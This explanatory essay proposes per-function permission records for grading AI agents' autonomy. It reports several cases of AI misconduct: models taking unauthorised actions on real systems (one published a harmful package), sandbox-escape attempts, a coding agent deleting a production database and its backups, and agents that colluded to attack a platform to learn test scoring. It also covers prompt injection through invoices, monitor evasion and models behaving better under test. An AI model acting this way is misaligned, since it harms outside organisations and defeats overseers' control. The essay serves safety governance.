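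In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine, and Anthropic had not prescribed a method. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

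The model had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without the earlier steps, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions.

The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, and nobody asked the model during the incident. But Anthropic also replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell from a peak of about 88% early in the run to almost zero by the time the model published the package. The model's ability to read the evidence seems to have depended on what it was already doing, a problem that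 better sensors would not solve.

An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise. An agent's operational design domain therefore has to cover what the agent has permission to act on as well as where it is operating.

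Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as these, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Its explanations of the incidents are less certain than its account of what happened, because they rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not show how the models reached their decisions.

### Building the conditions instead of detecting them

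One reply is to create an artificial ODD, with boundaries that the agent cannot cross and so doesn't have to recognise. A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment in which an agent can reach only the files and programs that its operator has put there. A restricted account does something similar on ordinary systems, for example by letting an agent read a database but not change it. Metros use the same idea when they install platform doors.

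Confining an agent to a test area works only if the agent can't reach anything outside it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, while working on a routine task in a test area. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone asked for them. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent's access credentials worked in both places, so only an instruction separated the test area from the live database.

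Anthropic's experiments suggest that an instruction can be a weak limit on what an agent does. A reminder not to touch anything outside the task stopped Mythos 5 from doing so in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), an IBM engineer's design for company computer systems, proposes a stricter rule, under which permission to act may depend only on facts that something other than the agent has confirmed. The agent's own account of the situation can tighten its limits but never loosen them. Anthropic's results support this rule. One of its monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read reasoning in which the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation, and about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

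A sandbox also doesn't help when the work needs the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. For such work, the operator has to limit what the agent can do on each site or service it reaches, which is harder than isolating the agent.

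### Stopping is safe

Stopping is usually safe for a train and often for a car, but not for an aircraft or for a robot halfway through an operation. Many software agents can also cause harm by stopping partway through a task. Suppose an agent has to pay 200 employees and stops after 120. If it stays stopped, 80 people go unpaid. If someone restarts it without a reliable record of who has been paid, it may pay the first 120 twice. If someone tries to reverse the payments, some of the money may already be gone.

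A stop command may not work on a software agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used toolkits for building agents and found that pausing, cancelling or timing out a job did not reliably prevent further actions.

Goujon replaces the minimal risk condition with *rollback*, which means returning a system to an earlier recorded state. Anything an agent does alone must be reversible in less than five minutes, and everything else goes to a person, however minor it seems. The five-minute limit is a design target, and Goujon reports no measurements. The time is also counted only from when someone detects the problem, so an agent that has sent the wrong prices to a web shop for a month could meet the target and still leave a month of wrong orders.

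Within a closed workspace, rollback can be faster than any car's emergency stop. *Cordon* (2026) measured a median of about four milliseconds over 15 trials. Outside the workspace it is harder. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for fully undoing an action:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- the agent's existing permissions allow it to restore that state without anyone's help;
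- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

A sent email fails the last requirement, even if the agent can delete its own copy. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes and put 115 of them, or 21%, in the least reversible class. That share may be too low. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 kept their original rating and 67 were rated less reversible. Anthropic's finding that agents rarely take irreversible actions is compatible with this figure, because an agent may have a tool for sending payments and seldom use it.

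Rollback can also do damage. Suppose an agent makes a mistake while rewriting the first paragraph of a shared report, and a colleague then corrects the third. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removes both the mistake and the colleague's correction. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a method that merged the versions kept later changes to other paragraphs but left overlapping changes for someone to sort out.

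The saved copy must survive the failure as well. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. The deletion took nine seconds, which left a human supervisor almost no time to step in. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Like the reverse-running detector at Yokohama, the backups were not independent of what they were meant to protect.

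Delaying an action's effects is often better than undoing them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that holding outside actions in a queue until they have been checked reduced irreversible mistakes. The payroll agent could prepare all 200 payments, wait for the list to be checked, and then release them together. Stopping before the release would be safe if the payments are not yet due. After the release, recovery depends on the bank. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that all the recovery systems it compares depend on outside providers in the same way.

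### One machine has one supervisor

Trains and cars usually have one driver each. Remote operation has already weakened the assumption of one person per vehicle, since each of Waymo's remote assistants covers dozens of vehicles. But Waymo knows how many cars it has, whereas a software agent can divide a job among ten new agents, each of which may start more.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an extreme case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During a cybersecurity test that the AI company OpenAI ran in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

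The agents also organised themselves. One of them gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

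Separate grades for the 1,200 agents would not have shown the danger, because it came from what they did together. The number of agents also makes them hard to supervise. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. A person watching the test live would have been even less able to follow it.

This was a test with unusual models and some impossible tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents cooperate in ways nobody intended. A milder problem could arise in any shop if one agent lowers a price to clear old stock and another responds to the rise in sales by ordering more of the same product. Goujon warns that actions can work against each other even when each has permission. They are also harder to undo, because reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others, as *A Five-Plane Reference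 Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes.

Shipping offers a partial answer, because under the MASS Code, adding a ship to a remote operations centre can lead to a review of the existing approval. A company could similarly approve a group of agents up to a fixed number, give new agents no more permissions than the agent that started them, and review the approval before the group grows. But this limit depends on keeping the agents apart from other groups, and OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared service they needed for ordinary work.

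### The approved system stays the same

A regulator can approve one unit of a braking system and expect the next thousand to work the same way. Software has made this less true of physical machines. Cars receive updates after they leave the factory, and a major update to an autonomous ship can lead to a new survey.

Agents change more often than the machines these scales were written for, and several people can change them. The company that supplies the model may replace it, the developer may rewrite the instructions, and the user may connect a bank account. Even a new version of the same model can behave very differently. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, the share of runs in which a model tried to get out of its sandbox was 35% for Claude Opus 4.8, 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. A certificate for an agent that used Mythos 5 would poorly describe the same agent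 a few months later if it had moved to Mythos 5.1. A change of model can also raise the rate, as a switch from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 would.

Developers can repeat the tests after every significant change to an agent. They can run 1,000 simulated tasks overnight, while a car may need months on the road. But evidence from the old version may no longer count. If every new version has to complete 1,000 tasks without a failure, an agent that changes every week needs 52,000 test tasks a year. That may be practical for invoices, where a computer can check the answers, but not for legal advice that a lawyer has to read.

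Repeated tests can also miss a change. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on respecting boundaries and one without. The version without it did slightly worse on behavioural tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake.

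### Nobody is trying to deceive the system

The physical scales mostly treat the environment as difficult, not hostile. Fog can hide a truck, for example, but nobody times it for when a car is least able to cope. Physical systems do sometimes face hostile interference, such as false GPS signals that have misled ships about their position. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which means protecting the system from hostile people or conditions around it.

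Agents need both, because they read emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, an invoice might include an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details. A human clerk would probably find this odd, but an agent's real instructions also arrive as text, so it may follow this one.

The failure rates behind a grade become unreliable when someone tries to deceive the agent. Suppose an agent mishandles one invoice layout in a thousand. With honest suppliers, it may fail on about 0.1% of invoices, but an attacker who discovers that layout will use it every time.

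One response is to restrict what an agent can do after it has read something. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on records of 2,158 earlier runs. Once an agent has read any data, the rule requires approval for every action that could send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or changes data, would have done so in 18 of them.

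The more protective rule produced only nine more approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs. But each rule produced about 1,900 requests, or roughly 1.6 per run, and people who see that many may stop reading them. All the runs used one older model, and nobody saw the requests, so the study can't show how many attacks a person would have refused.

### The system behaves the same under test

A brake works the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Some physical machines have behaved differently when tested, most famously Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Because engineers had written that software deliberately, investigators could find it and regulators could ban it. Anthropic warns that AI models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it without anyone having programmed them to.

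More realistic tests can help, as can checking the agent's work in normal use, much as European regulators now measure car emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. But checks in normal use come after release, so they may find a problem only once it has done some harm.

### A verdict on each feature

None of the seven features transfers unchanged. In the table, a feature transfers with changes if an operator can make the assumption behind it roughly true by restricting or retesting the agent, and fails if the operator needs a different kind of evidence.

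| Feature of the physical scales | Verdict | What an operator of software agents would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | Transfers with changes | A grade for each named job, with a fixed set of tools |
| ODD that the system can detect | Transfers with changes | A boundary that something other than the agent enforces |
| Stopping as the safe state | Transfers with changes | A way to hold or undo each action, and a person's approval where neither is possible |
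| One supervisor for one machine | Fails | Tests of the whole group as well as of each agent |
| Approved system that stays the same | Transfers with changes | Approval for one version, with new tests after significant changes |
| Environment that doesn't deceive | Fails | Separate security tests against people who are trying to mislead the agent |
| Same behaviour under test | Fails | Evidence from real use as well as from tests |

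## How could a software agent be graded?

Enough of the older scales carries over to make a useful record of what an agent may do, though not to give it a single number. The record has one entry for each of the agent's functions, and each entry has seven fields:

| Field | What it records | Industry it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Function | One named job | Rail, which lists the functions of running a train |
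| Permitted actions | What the agent may do in that job, and up to what limit | Surgery, where a robot may carry out a plan that the surgeon chose |
| ODD | The conditions in which the permission holds | Road vehicles |
| Human role | Whether a person approves, can object or finds out afterwards | Undersea machines |
| Fallback | The state the work stays in if something fails, and who recovers it | Shipping |
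| Evidence | The tests and results behind the permission | Aviation, with its landing statistics |
| End of validity | The date or event that ends the permission | Shipping, with its provisional certificates and repeat surveys |

Grading a software agent also requires that something other than the agent enforce the limits, and that the evidence include attempts to deceive the agent.

### An agent that pays invoices

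Suppose a furniture maker receives about 2,000 invoices under €500 a month and uses an agent to deal with them. The agent matches each invoice to an order and a delivery note. It pays sums under €500 after a 24-hour hold. It also handles suppliers' requests to change their bank details. The company's record might look like this:

| Field | Matching invoices | Paying sums under €500 | Changing bank details |
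|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, orders and delivery notes; mark an invoice as matched | Schedule one payment per matched invoice, up to 400 a month without approval | Draft a change, but not save it |
| ODD | Invoices in euros from known suppliers, with an order number | Monday to Thursday, with the bank connection and payment log working | Requests from known suppliers through the supplier website |
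| Human role | Clerk handles unmatched invoices and checks 50 random matches a week | Clerk sees the queue and can cancel a payment during the hold | Clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file, and a manager approves |
| Fallback | Invoice stays unmatched and unpaid; clerk matches it by hand | Payment stays in the queue; payments manager checks the bank's records before releasing it | Old details stay and payments to the supplier pause; manager contacts the supplier |
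| Evidence | 200 altered invoices, none of which the agent accepted | 600 proposed payments with no harmful error, and attempts to trick the agent with false invoices | 40 correct drafts, and 100 failed attempts by testers to save a change without approval |
| End of validity | New model or invoice software, or six months | New model, instructions or tools, one harmful error, or three months | New model, any change saved without approval, or three months |

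The agent schedules payments only from Monday to Thursday because a 24-hour hold that began on Friday evening would end on Saturday, when no clerk is there to object. The bank's software runs the hold, so the agent can't shorten it.

### Are 600 payments enough?

In this example, a harmful error is a payment to the wrong account, for the wrong amount, or for an invoice the company has already paid. During the trial the agent proposed 600 payments, and a clerk approved each one before it went out. A mistake that the clerk stopped would still have counted, because the company wanted to measure the agent and not the clerk. The company also waited for the suppliers' next monthly statements, since a supplier who is underpaid may not complain for weeks.

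By the 3/*n* rule, if 600 payments produce no harmful errors, the upper bound on the harmful error rate is about 0.5%. At 2,000 payments a month, that rate would mean an average of 10 harmful errors a month, which could cost up to €5,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the company has no evidence of that yet.

Suppose the company can tolerate a loss of €1,000 a month, or two errors of €500. It can let the agent make 400 payments a month without approval (400 × 0.5% = 2), while a clerk approves the other 1,600. To let the agent make all 2,000 without approval, the company needs an upper bound of 0.1%, which takes 3,000 payments without a harmful error. The agent proposes all 2,000 payments each month, including those a clerk approves, so the remaining 2,400 would take about five weeks.

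Even with these averages, one misread layout can spoil 20 payments at once. The hold helps because a clerk who notices one odd payment can freeze the whole queue.

The same arithmetic rules out autonomy for changes to bank details. At 15 requests a month, the company would need 40 months to collect 600, and the model would probably change several times in that period. A clean record with honest suppliers would also be weak evidence of how the agent would handle fraudsters, and a fraudster who gets one change through receives every later payment to that supplier. A person should therefore keep approving these changes, perhaps permanently. Liu and Liu similarly argue that greater autonomy is optional in medical AI and that human approval for each patient may remain the right arrangement.

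### What a single level would hide

On Sheridan and Verplank's list, the agent matches invoices at Level 7, because it does the job and reports afterwards. It makes payments at Level 6, where a person can object before it acts, and handles bank details at Level 5, where a person has to approve.

No single level would describe the whole agent accurately. Level 6, the middle one, which the company might choose, would mean that new bank details take effect unless somebody objects, and the company needs to prevent that. Level 7 would be worse, because the clerk would hear about payments only after they had gone out. Level 5 would suggest that a clerk approves every match, so a manager who relied on it would plan for staff the company doesn't need.

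None of the three numbers tells the payments manager what to do if the bank connection fails halfway through a batch.

### Rules for changing permissions

The company should make permissions slow to widen and quick to narrow, because a needless restriction wastes some of a clerk's time, while a needless permission can lead to the loss of a supplier's whole account.

To widen a permission, the company needs evidence from the work it wants to add. A clean record on smaller invoices isn't enough to raise the payment limit to €1,000, because larger invoices may come from different suppliers and have more items to check. The agent should propose the larger payments for approval until it has a record with them. The company should change one limit at a time, so it knows what to reverse if errors appear. Someone who doesn't benefit from the time saved should sign the change.

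Any clerk should be able to narrow a permission immediately, without proving that the agent was at fault. After one harmful error, for example, every payment would need approval again while the company looks for the cause. Every payment should also need approval if the clerk who watches the queue is ill and nobody replaces them.

Withdrawal is for when the company no longer trusts its own controls, such as when the agent finds a way around the hold. The company should then cancel the agent's access to the bank, because an instruction to stop may not work, and freeze the payments already in the queue. If the agent returns, it needs approval for everything again.

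### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah already widens a medical AI's permissions in stages. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes without prior approval and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

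The pilot has an entry for almost every field in the record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the function as diagnosing and treating acne that isn't severe, and limits the permitted actions to low-risk skin treatments. The conditions exclude patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. If a patient doesn't meet the conditions, the system blocks the prescription or passes the case to a person. The office's signed contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months, and the company can't change its safety protocol unless all parties sign.

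The FAQ describes the stages differently from the press account. At first, two physicians approve each prescription. The AI can move to the next stage only after it has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and has missed no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that rule out a prescription. Reviews then become weekly, followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. This is the state's general model, so Nolla's own numbers may differ. The difference from the press account matters because a company can reach its hundredth patient simply by waiting, without showing that its AI agrees with physicians.

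Catching every hard stop is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 20 of the first 500 patients have a condition that should stop the AI, and it catches all 20. Only those 20 patients tested this ability, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 14%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 15%, slightly too high for so few cases.) A better test would add several hundred simulated patients with such conditions.

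The rules for narrowing are stricter than those for widening. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can also end the agreement at any time.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows why each function should be graded on its own evidence. Under the original rule, the AI could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. If 240 had been for blood pressure and 10 for asthma, both groups of medicines would have moved to lighter review. The revised rule requires 250 prescriptions for each group.

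This pilot has been more controversial. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered a letter of concern signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. Researchers also criticized the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, noting that public documents don't show whether the AI can see a patient's laboratory results. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some of the medicines need blood tests to be safe, so an ODD that mentions those tests is of little use if the AI can't read the results.

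### Permissions that expire

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes something similar for agents that do security work. The matrix has a row for each workflow where a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row has an expiry date and records how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, what risk remains, and what would reopen the decision.

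Within a row, Zeltser sets a separate autonomy level for each of five kinds of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. For example, an agent that removes fraudulent emails may read every mailbox by itself but need approval for each deletion. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser explains how the company could safely widen that permission. If the agent quarantines suspicious messages instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any removed by mistake, so the agent can remove routine messages without approval. The company might narrow the permission again if the agent removed two legitimate messages in a quarter.

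The expiry date is the most useful part because it gives the company a reason to look again at the evidence for a permission that might otherwise go unquestioned. The risk is that managers renew every permission without reading the evidence. When its permission expires, the invoice agent should go back to proposing payments for approval, since stopping completely would leave suppliers unpaid.

Zeltser says the matrix would also suit an agent that pays invoices, but the furniture maker would need to divide its rows carefully. Marking an invoice as matched and saving a new bank account both count as "writing", so a single level would cover both if the company put all its invoice work in one row. The matrix has no column for evidence, although Zeltser expects agents to earn autonomy through their track record. It does list the person who answers for each permission, and the furniture maker's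 record should too.

### Objections to a longer record

The most obvious objection is the amount of work. Three functions with seven fields make 21 entries, and a company with 30 such agents would have 630. Under Zeltser's limit, though, a company needs rows only where mistakes are damaging or hard to reverse, so an agent that only suggests meeting times could do without one. The record also replaces some work that a careful company would do anyway, but many companies aren't careful. In a 2026 SANS survey that Zeltser cites, 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security as informal, with no policy. For them, even two or three rows would be new work, though probably worth doing.

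Gaming the evidence is a more serious problem, because a record with numbers in it looks objective. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of making 600 payments without an error. If a company tests 20 versions with that error rate and reports only the best, the chance that at least one makes no errors is about 64%. The record should list every attempt, including failures. If a version makes one error in 600 payments, the company should keep that error in the record rather than restart the count. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 0.8%, and the company can decide whether that is good enough.

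Somebody independent should also check the developer's figures. Doctronic says its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. According to Nonalgorithmic, the state began reviewing such figures only later, with ten volunteer clinicians. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests recorded from January to September 2026. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. Those 13 cases don't contradict the 97% figure, but they are more useful to a regulator, because a disagreement over safety matters more than one over wording.

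Utah also says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a person. That is hard to guarantee. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, so every case that needs a physician's time is likely to cost it money.

Few users would read all 21 entries, but each needs only part of the record. The clerk needs two sentences: "Payments under €500 leave after 24 hours unless you cancel them. Bank details never change without a phone call and a manager's approval." The payments manager needs the fallback row, and an auditor needs the evidence. The short version should come from the same file as the full record, or the two will soon differ.

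The hardest objection is that functions can be safe separately but harmful together. Suppose a dishonest supplier splits an inflated bill of €4,500 into ten invoices of €450. Each might match part of a real order, and each is below the limit, so the agent could pay all ten. The furniture maker could set limits for the whole agent, as the MASS Code does with a ship's operational envelope. For example, it could require approval for paying any supplier more than €1,000 per week and block automatic payments to an account that changed in the last 30 days.

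These limits cover only one agent. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that most debates about autonomy confuse how far to trust a single agent with how well someone can coordinate many. If the furniture maker adds a second agent that places orders, the first could match invoices to orders that no person has seen. The company would have to test the two together before it relied on either record, and it can't test every combination if it has 30 agents. The record therefore suits a few agents with separate jobs better than a large group that shares its work.

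### A test against a single level

There seems to be no direct evidence that a record like this works better than a single level. Liu and Liu say their clinical scale still needs tests of how much work it takes and whether it affects care.

An experiment could compare the two. Researchers would recruit 240 people who work in accounts and give them all the same invoice agent, the same manual and 20 minutes to prepare. A third would also get a single level with its definition, a third the full record, and a third the two-sentence version. Each person would then choose the agent's permissions and supervise it for two hours in a simulated accounts department.

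The simulation would include problems that the participants don't expect:

- a duplicate invoice;
- a large bill split into small ones;
- a forged request to change bank details;
- a bank connection that fails halfway through a batch.

The researchers would measure how much money each person lost, how long they took to recover, and how much time they spent on checks. They would add the time it took to write the record. With 80 people in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 20% in the share of people who let the forged request through.

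The results could easily count against the full record. If people given the full record lost as much money as those given a level, its extra entries would not have reduced losses. If the two-sentence version did just as well, users should get that version, and the full record would be worth keeping only for managers and auditors.

A second part would test whether graders agree. Two people would independently grade the same 30 agents from their settings and manuals, once with a level and once with a record. A record has more fields to disagree about, so comparing the raw scores would be unfair. The researchers could instead ask what each grade implies for particular actions, such as whether the agent may pay a €300 invoice while the clerk is away, and count how often the two graders' answers match.

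Two hours in a simulator can't reproduce months of routine work, when people stop reading and permissions go out of date. A longer trial could introduce the records in 20 real accounts departments, one after another in random order over a year. Researchers would compare losses and staff time before and after each department started using the records, with the departments still waiting as a control.
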